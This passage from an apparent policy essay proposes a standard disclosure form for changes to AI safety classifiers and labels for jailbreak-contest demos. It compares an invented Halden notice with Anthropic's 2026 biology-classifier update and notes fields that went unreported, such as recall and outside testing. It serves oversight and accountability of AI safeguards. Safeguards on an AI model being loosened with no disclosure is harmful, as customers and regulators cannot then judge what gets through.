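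Developers would still decide which level a change belongs to, and they have a reason to choose the lowest. An evaluator should therefore inspect a random sample of the internal records and rerun some of the tests, so developers would need to keep their old classifiers. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised to investigate internally within 30 days if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards. It did not promise a public notice or an outside check.

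### What goes in the notice

A fixed form is better than a free description because readers can see which fields are empty. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared developers' safety frameworks with the changes the developers reported. One developer had weakened its response to a high level of risk, from not releasing the model to deploying it with safeguards, and said so in its changelog. In another case, a clause on third-party evaluation had become discretionary, but neither the changelog nor the accompanying post mentioned access for outside evaluators. Someone who read only that changelog would have had no reason to check whether the clause had changed.

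The recall figures need the most care. The developer should test both versions on the same prompts, none of which it has used for training, and report the number of prompts and a confidence interval. If the rules changed, it should grade both versions under both the old and new rules, so that reclassified requests still count. It should give separate figures for any topic or surface where the result differs noticeably from the average.

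The table shows this form completed for Halden's invented change and for Anthropic's biology update of 7 August 2026, which reduced how often Fable 5 sent biology requests to a weaker model. "Not stated" means the information isn't in the main text of Anthropic's announcement.

| Field | Halden's notice (invented) | Anthropic's biology update |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Chemistry classifier 1.3 replaced by 1.4 on 7 December 2026 | Announced on 7 August 2026; classifier versions not stated |
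| What changed, and why | Higher threshold, after complaints from students | Rewritten constitution, new training data and retraining, to reduce false positives |
| Scope before | Chemical weapons and dangerous pesticides | Almost all biology queries |
| Scope after | No change | Far fewer blocks on health, education and clinical questions; virology, toxicology and molecular design still blocked |
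| After a flag | Refusal, as before | Fallback to Opus 5; the earlier change from Opus 4.8 not stated |
| Surfaces | App and API, with the same results on both | "Across our product surfaces"; separate results not stated |
| Exemptions | 214 customers, as before | Plans for trusted access; existing exemptions not stated |
| False positives before and after | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) and 0.1% (0.05–0.18%) of 10,000 harmless prompts | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks; false-positive rates not stated |
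| Recall before and after | 95.0% (94.0–95.9%) and 85.0% (83.4–86.5%) of 2,000 harmful prompts | The new classifier "would still generally trigger"; rates not stated |
| Test set and grading rules | Same unused prompts for both versions, graded under unchanged rules | Not stated |
| Who checked | An outside evaluator reran both versions | Internal and external experts commented on the rules; who tested the classifier not stated |
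| Earlier claims that no longer hold | "Catches 95%" (January 2026); red-team results apply only to version 1.3 | Not stated |

Halden's notice describes a worse outcome than anything Anthropic reported, but it is more useful to a customer. The school chatbot company, for example, would know that it now needs its own filter. Doctors and virologists could learn what to expect from Fable 5 by reading Anthropic's announcement, but a government adviser would find much less information there about whether more dangerous requests were getting through.

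Anthropic could probably have filled in several more fields without helping attackers. It had tested whether the new classifier still blocked harmful and dual-use content, so it must have had some results. If exact figures seemed too sensitive to publish, it could have published a limit, such as "recall fell by no more than one percentage point", and given the figures to an evaluator. A comparison under the old rules would have been especially useful because Anthropic had rewritten them.

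The outside experts' comments cannot replace an independent test. An expert can confirm that a rule sensibly separates vaccine questions from weapons questions, but the classifier may still apply the rule badly.

To fill in the last field, Anthropic would have had to review its launch claims about Fable 5. Its June figure, that under 5% of sessions had a fallback, was probably out of date, and the red teaming before launch had tested an older biology classifier. A short list of such claims would have saved readers from working this out themselves.

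A notice also becomes outdated when exemptions change. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Under the rule above, this new group of exempt users would need its own notice.

### Labelling a demo

Developers should label a demo when it opens, because news reports and social media posts may spread the result before any technical report appears. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, is a useful precedent because full compliance requires a developer to state which safeguards were active on each model version it tested and how hard testers tried to get past them.

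The demo rule proposed here extends that idea. The label should identify the guarded model and the classifier version, list the topics and dates, and explain what help participants receive. It should also state whether any customer currently uses the system and which parts the developer expects to change before deployment. The same label should appear beside the results, since many people will never see the contest's entry page.

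For Anthropic's demo, a label of this kind could have read:

> This is a research system that our customers do not use. It guards a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against eight questions about chemical weapons. We will leave the system unchanged from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants learn from an automatic grader whether their answers pass. We may change the classifier's size, scope and strictness before deploying it, and these results will not apply to the new version.

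If Anthropic hadn't yet designed the May classifiers in February, it could not have described them then. The developer therefore has to update the label when it first deploys a related system. One added sentence would have been enough here: "The classifiers we deployed on 22 May 2025 are smaller, aim for fewer false positives and at first cover only biological weapons."
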